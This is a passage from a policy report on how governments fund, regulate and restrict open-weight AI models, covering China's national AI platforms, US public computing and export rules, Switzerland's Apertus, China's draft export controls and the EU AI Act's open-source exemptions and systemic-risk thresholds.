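1. A company or research institute picks a specific field of AI and applies, either on its own initiative or on a provincial government's recommendation. In principle each field gets only one platform.
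2. Experts chosen by the ministry review the application and hear a report from the applicant. They consider its technology, its plan and the services it expects to provide. The experts can include people who run existing platforms.
3. The ministry makes the final choice, taking into account the experts' opinions and its own plans for AI.
4. The host builds the platform and sends a yearly report to the provincial government, which checks it and passes it to the ministry.

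The host must also do research with universities and other companies and turn the results into products. It has to provide outsiders with standard test data, ready-made models and software, and help small companies develop and test products on the platform. The host is the main funder of this work, although it can charge for some of its technology.

The ministry can close a platform if the host can no longer carry out its duties or if the platform has "a negative effect on society". The first ground is fairly clear, but the second is so vague that the ministry could probably apply it to almost anything it disliked. A host could invest heavily in a platform and then lose its official status with little basis for an appeal.

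Companies had good reasons to accept these terms. According to DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019), Baidu got places to test its cars, Tencent got access to public medical data and SenseTime got access to surveillance systems. Hosts could also shape the technical standards that smaller companies would have to follow. In return, the smaller companies could use data, software and sometimes computing power through the host's platform.

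This arrangement is open in a narrower sense than a published model, because the small company depends on the host's servers and terms, much like the customer of a closed model. Having one platform per field avoids duplication, but it gives the host an advantage over rivals the ministry did not choose. Letting people from existing platforms judge new applicants could add to that advantage. DigiChina is more optimistic, since common standards can make it easier to switch suppliers and many of the hosts competed in one another's fields.

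There is little public evidence of what the platforms achieved. DigiChina thought in 2019 that the companies would probably have built similar platforms without the government, and that it was too early to judge the effect on smaller firms. Baidu and Alibaba had commercial reasons to attract developers anyway, so a list of software released or developers registered would not show what the government's involvement added. A good evaluation would compare small companies that used a platform with similar ones that did not, or fields where the ministry approved a host with fields where it narrowly rejected one.

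The later history of Chinese AI is only limited evidence of the programme's effects. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, three of the country's best-known developers of open models, were not among the fifteen hosts. Alibaba was, but its platform was for city management. The ministry picked strong companies, but its list poorly predicted where the most important open work would come from. The platforms may still have trained engineers or helped small firms in ways that nobody has measured.

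Singapore's Open Innovation Platform, which a government agency launched in 2018, has almost the same name as China's platforms but works quite differently. Companies and public bodies post specific problems, and technology firms compete to solve them, often for prize money. Unlike in China, the organisation with the problem sets the task, and no single company becomes the official host for a field.

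### Public computing and public models

Some researchers have good ideas but cannot afford the computers to test them. A government can help by lending them computing power, paying for a model that everyone can study, or building one itself.

The United States began lending computing power in January 2024 through a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, runs it with other federal agencies. Companies including Nvidia and Microsoft donated computing time and software. American researchers and teachers apply with proposed projects, and successful applicants get free access to computers, data and models. The pilot is much smaller than a full version, which an official task force estimated in 2023 would cost $2.6 billion over six years. It has supported several hundred projects,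 but that count doesn't show how many would have gone ahead without it.

In 2025 the NSF and Nvidia also agreed to support new open models from Ai2, the non-profit laboratory behind Olmo. The project, Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, is worth $152 million in total. According to Wells, in *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*, Nvidia's share includes advanced computers and the software to run them. Researchers at the universities of Washington, New Hampshire and New Mexico and at the University of Hawaii at Hilo are taking part. Ai2 has promised to give researchers the models and software free or at low cost.

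The case for this grant is that some research needs a model's training data as well as its weights. Most commercial developers have little reason to pay for a fully open model, because the benefit goes mostly to other people. Nvidia is an exception because it sells the chips. Its involvement makes public money go further but also ties a piece of national research equipment to one supplier.

Switzerland built its model, Apertus, inside public institutions. The federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and its training data covered more than 1,800 languages. The developers aimed to comply with European copyright law, which limited the text they could use.

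The larger version took roughly 6 million hours of processor time on a public supercomputer, worth about $12 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Staff, data preparation and failed experiments would add to that cost, while the supercomputer already existed and also serves other sciences. The model was cheap by the standards of the largest AI companies, but its first version was far behind their best models.

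That comparison is somewhat unfair to Apertus, because its developers expected other organisations to adapt it and did not mainly intend it as a chatbot. An organisation might adapt it to a language that commercial models handle badly, or to work that requires a model with known training data. The programme's success depends mainly on whether enough organisations do this, and download counts would be a poor measure of that.

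Public models also age quickly. The Swiss team released version 1.1 in June 2026 and version 1.5 in July, less than a year after the original. A supercomputer or a published dataset can stay useful for years, but a government that wants a competitive model has to keep paying for new ones.

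## How governments regulate and promote open release

Governments that pay for open models also have to decide what private developers may publish. In early December 2026, the United States had no general rule against publishing weights. The European Union imposed extra obligations on developers of the models trained with the most compute, and China encouraged open release while drafting export controls that could restrict some of it.

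### United States: from monitoring to promotion

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration to study open weights. In July 2024 the agency advised the government to monitor them but not yet restrict them. It judged open models by their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It proposed that officials collect evidence of dangerous abilities, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if a model showed those signs, possibly by limiting access.

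The first American export rule for weights followed in January 2025. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one, since foreigners could already download something better. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect and has not replaced it, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

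The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than the telecommunications agency by actively supporting open models. It argued that they could become world standards in business and research, which would give influence abroad to the country that made them. The plan left the decision to release with the developer but created no legal right to publish weights. It promised to help start-ups and academics get computing power. It also told government testers to examine Chinese models, and CAISI, the government's testing centre, has tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

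In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on the risks of advanced models that called for a voluntary process in which developers give the government access up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide until 1 July. The directive worked only because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled.

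### The exemption for open models

In August, three people familiar with the White House's voluntary process for vetting AI models said it would not cover open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua, citing American media, reported that the government wanted to review only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Open models could lose their exemption if they made a large enough advance.

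Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials also told companies they were considering adding open models to the framework. The White House did not publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check exactly what it exempts.

The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy than as a way to reduce risk. It spares smaller American developers a delay while they compete with Chinese developers. But testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can withdraw an open model afterwards.

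A possible defence is that the best American open models are months behind the closed ones, so officials will often have already tested a stronger model. They can then estimate roughly what an open model can do, but not how easily people can strip its safeguards or what they can do with it afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* therefore opposes both banning open models and exempting them from risk reduction. That position is more consistent than the government's, although a small laboratory would need a cheaper procedure than OpenAI's.

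### The July 2026 letter

By July the administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and American companies feared that these would extend to open models in general. On 24 July Nvidia and 24 other companies published an open letter against such restrictions. Lawfare later reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others had signed.

In the letter, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces in full, the companies make the familiar case that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers control. In their more distinctive argument about safety, they accept that nobody can recall released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but answer that closed models can also fail or leak, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They want defenders to have models as capable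 as those attackers use.

They asked the government for four things:

- more computing power for start-ups and researchers
- investment in shared datasets, tools and tests
- no "premature restrictions" on open models
- a legal distinction between ordinary distillation and unlawful copying from closed models

The letter does not mention China, although the proposals that prompted it were about Chinese models. This let companies with different interests sign it. Nvidia sells chips, many other signatories host models, and DoorDash used Moonshot's Kimi for some internal tasks. OpenAI and Google also signed, even though both keep their best models closed, but Anthropic did not.

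Closed developers can meet part of the defenders' need by approving them for access in advance. A released model is also much harder to repair than open-source software, which weakens the letter's comparison between the two. The companies are more persuasive on distillation, because a broad ban would also apply to developers who distil their own models.

### Should the United States restrict Chinese models?

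U.S. officials considered several measures short of banning Chinese AI. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios, mentions limits on government purchasing, security warnings and use of the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Lawfare adds a possible order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were also possible.

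The Entity List would probably do less than its supporters hope, because it mainly controls what Americans send to a listed company, not what they download from it. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, yet Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 model to investigate a break-in in 2026. Sanctions that forbade dealings with a developer could go further, for example by stopping American hosts from paying it licence fees.

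The fullest case for action came in November from a seven-month investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. The committees compared Chinese models with equipment from Huawei, which spread through American phone networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. The committees expect models to be harder to remove because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

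The comparison is useful for tracing and replacement costs. It is less useful for supplier control, because the supplier cannot switch off or alter weights that a company runs on its own machines. But a hidden fault could be serious if the model works as an agent with access to files and networks.

The committees combine two kinds of risk that call for different remedies. Dependence, hidden behaviour and distillation are concerns about Chinese developers, while the removal of safeguards, which the committees say costs a few thousand dollars, is a concern about any open model. The committees describe break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Forbidding American companies to use DeepSeek would not have prevented that attacker from using it.

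A ban would also hurt the businesses it was meant to protect. Airbnb told Reuters that it used a small number of Chinese models, all through American hosts that kept its data separate. If the government banned such hosting, some companies would buy American models and others might turn to less careful hosts abroad. The committees found that the United States had no open alternative that matched the Chinese models on price and performance. This supports their proposal to build one, but it also means that a ban would be expensive if it came before that alternative existed.

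By mid-November, officials were discussing a milder measure. According to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), companies would have to say on their websites if they used Chinese models. Disclosure would give customers useful information at little cost. But a bare label would not distinguish a company that sends customers' data to a server in China from one that runs a tested model offline. Companies also may not know the origin of a model inside software they buy.

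In September, Congress advanced a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). However, the White House had left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 critical technologies, Stan reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026).

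In early December 2026, Americans could still publish open weights and download Chinese ones without a federal licence. The pre-release process remained voluntary, and its text remained secret. The disclosure plan was still a proposal. The threat of restrictions may have made some companies more cautious, but it had not stopped Chinese models from leading on OpenRouter.

### China: encouragement with conditions

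In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI+" policy, a plan to spread AI through the economy by 2035. *Opinions of the State Council* (2025) calls for support for open-source communities and for projects with international influence. It encourages universities to count open-source work towards students' course credits and academics' professional records. It also describes AI as an international public good and promises to help developing countries build their own abilities. The policy calls for better security assessments, and it does not require any company to publish weights.

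Xi Jinping repeated both themes, openness and control, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Many observers took his call to "encourage open source and openness" as an endorsement of open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi turned next to security and control. The phrase about openness also dates from a 2017 plan, before the current generation of language models existed. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

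China regulates AI services much more strictly than the release of model weights. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to follow content rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register. The rules exempt research and development that does not serve the Chinese public. A foreign company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it abroad does not have to follow these rules, though some political restrictions remain in the weights.

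Several proposals would extend control to the release itself. At a meeting organised by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing suggested three levels, as Cheung and Wang report:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file paperwork.
- Developers of strategic or frontier technology would need a security assessment and would face export controls.
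- Technology central to national security would normally stay closed.

Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed banning the release of weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, the second criterion would cover nearly every good programming model. These were academic proposals, but in July Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on the most advanced models.

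### The October 2026 draft export controls

On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or central government functions. Other important models would need a licence, according to an industry researcher quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

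The draft would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, and that exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final rules appear, exporters must register certain transfers.

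The exemption clearly covers models that people can already download. Whether it would cover a new model that contains restricted technology is less clear. If publishing the weights made them exempt, any developer could avoid the controls by releasing its model. The promise of simpler licences suggests that the ministry expects to review at least some open releases first.

So far the draft has not stopped leading developers from publishing. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the public consultation. Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max twelve days later, but it had good commercial reasons, and there is no public evidence that the government ordered it.

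### State strategy or company choice?

The House committees call open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and Cheung and Wang call it "calculated". The Chinese government has good reasons to favour it. Foreign developers improve Chinese models for free, Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to published weights, and government offices and the armed forces can run the models offline on secret data. Cheung and Wang also quote two Chinese scholars who expect countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

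These advantages explain why the state supports open release, but the order of events suggests that the state didn't start it. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, seven months before the State Council's policy. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a director at the company, said that R1's success changed its leaders' minds and that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API. ByteDance, however, kept its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba's engineers and managers reportedly disagreed about how much to release.

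Chinese companies probably chose open release for their own reasons, and the state then adopted it as a strategy. State support now affects those choices. The House committees say that leading developers lose large sums while receiving state investment and subsidised computing power, which makes it easier to keep giving models away. The government could also stop any major developer from publishing, so it at least tolerates each release.

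Webster thinks Chinese officials would restrict releases if the security risks outweighed the economic and diplomatic gains. He doubts that political dissent would prompt restrictions, because the government already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach many people. A serious cyberattack or a demonstrated biological danger seems more likely to do so. Officials may also expect American laboratories to encounter new dangers first, which would give China time to react. That expectation is reasonable while Chinese models trail American ones by several months, but it would not hold for dangers that came from the open release itself, such as criminals altering the weights.

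### European Union: lighter duties for open models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules on open models. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, including language models, began to apply in August 2025. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", meaning its abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

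| Duty | Free and open-source model | The same model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Prepare technical documentation for regulators** | Lifted | Applies |
| **Give information to companies that build on the model** | Lifted | Applies |
| **Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere** | Lifted | Applies |
| **Have a policy for obeying copyright law** | Applies | Applies |
| **Publish a summary of the training data** | Applies | Applies |
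| **Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model's security** | Does not apply | Applies |

To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The developer does not have to publish the training data or code. The Act's definition of "open source" is therefore closer to "open-weight with a permissive licence" than to the Open Source Initiative's definition.

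A separate exemption covers complete AI systems released under open-source licences, unless their use is prohibited, is high-risk or requires disclosure to users. A company that uses a free model to screen job applicants must still meet the rules for high-risk systems once those rules apply.

The European Commission published guidelines on licences in July 2025. They allow a developer to require credit, make others share altered versions on the same terms, and set proportionate limits on dangerous uses. But a model loses the exemption if the developer charges for access to it, or if its licence forbids commercial use, restricts companies above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

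On this reading, Apertus and Olmo 3 have suitable licences, but Llama 4 does not because of its limit of 700 million users. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 probably don't either, because large hosting companies need separate approval. Developers can still offer models under such licences in the EU if they prepare the required documents. Avoiding that work is a modest reason to choose a permissive licence, but it is unlikely to persuade a developer hoping for millions in hosting fees.

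### The threshold for systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is

training calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × number of training tokens

Apertus has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, below the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and a similar amount of training text, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, well above it. DeepSeek-V3 used only 37 billion of its weights for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. It did at least as well as Llama 3.1 on many tests with less than a tenth of the computing.

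A fixed threshold is easy to check before training, but it can miss efficient models. The Commission can therefore designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. A developer can also argue that a model above the threshold does not pose such a risk.

The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, because an open licence does not make a dangerous ability safe. The Act's introductory text adds that compliance may be harder to ensure after an open release, so the developer has to assess the model before releasing it. Critics can fairly object that the extra duties suit large companies better than universities, though few universities could afford to train a model above the systemic-risk threshold.

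### Companies that modify a model

Under the guidelines, a company that alters someone else's model normally becomes the legal developer of a new model only if its changes took more than a third as much computing as the original training. Its duties then cover only those changes.

Fine-tuning Apertus on 100 million tokens would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations, or 1/150,000 of the computing used in its original training. Reaching the limit would take 50,000 times as much. The high limit protects the many small firms that adapt open models. But removing a model's safeguards can also take very little computing, so a limit based on computing cannot separate harmless changes from dangerous ones. Lowering it would burden thousands of harmless projects and still be hard to enforce against anonymous projects.

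On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on these models with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly aimed to delay the rules for high-risk systems and kept the exemption for open general-purpose models.

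The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open model, such an order would affect little more than the official download, so fines do more to influence future releases than to fix problems with a model that is already out.

### What remains within a state's reach

Governments, like developers, have trouble recalling a model once copies have spread abroad. U.S. export rules also generally exempt published information, so weights uploaded to a public website fall outside the usual controls. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right "chokepoints".

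Regulation is most effective when it targets the developer, because a state can still prevent a release completely. Few companies can train a frontier model, and officials know which ones they are, so they could require tests, a delay or a licence. The case against such requirements is that tests are imperfect and a cautious regulator may block useful models for years. In the United States, a licence could also face a constitutional challenge, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is unsettled whether weights have the same protection. The greatest limit is that a state can control only developers in its own territory. The US government can question Meta before a release, for example, but only the Chinese government can give orders to Moonshot. A national rule therefore works best for a model that has no foreign equivalent.

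Hosting companies are the next best target for regulating large models, because running the full-size versions can require millions of dollars of hardware. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies that provide access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. A state can require domestic hosts to screen their customers even if the model's developer is abroad and will not cooperate.

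The drawbacks are loss of privacy and the risk of blocking defenders. Just Security warns that making developers check users' identities would destroy the core of open access. That objection is strong against checks on every download but weaker against checks on customers who rent a large model for extended hacking work. Neither kind of check would stop a criminal who runs a smaller model at home or uses a foreign host, and strict liability could drive honest customers abroad too.

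Public purchasing is the easiest power to use because a government can set conditions for its own suppliers without regulating everyone else. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) lists procurement bans among the measures American policymakers prefer to a general ban. Procurement bans protect sensitive offices and give domestic developers a market, but they don't restrict private use, and they work only if agencies know what they are buying. Reuters reported in September that an American government website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. A rule that suppliers must name the original model and show test results would be more useful than one based only on the product's brand.

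Chips are physical, and a few companies make the best ones, so a state can control them more easily than files. A developer's supply of chips also limits how many customers it can serve and how quickly it can train its next model. On 16 November the Commerce Department extended its controls to Chinese AI companies that use advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Previously, a company that could not import the chips could rent them in another country.

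These controls have some effect. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind because of this. But Chinese open models trailed by only months on most tests. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the controls limit Chinese computing power but did not stop DeepSeek. The controls may also encourage open release, because a company without enough chips to serve foreign customers gives up less by letting others host its model. They give Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips. They have no effect on models that are already public.
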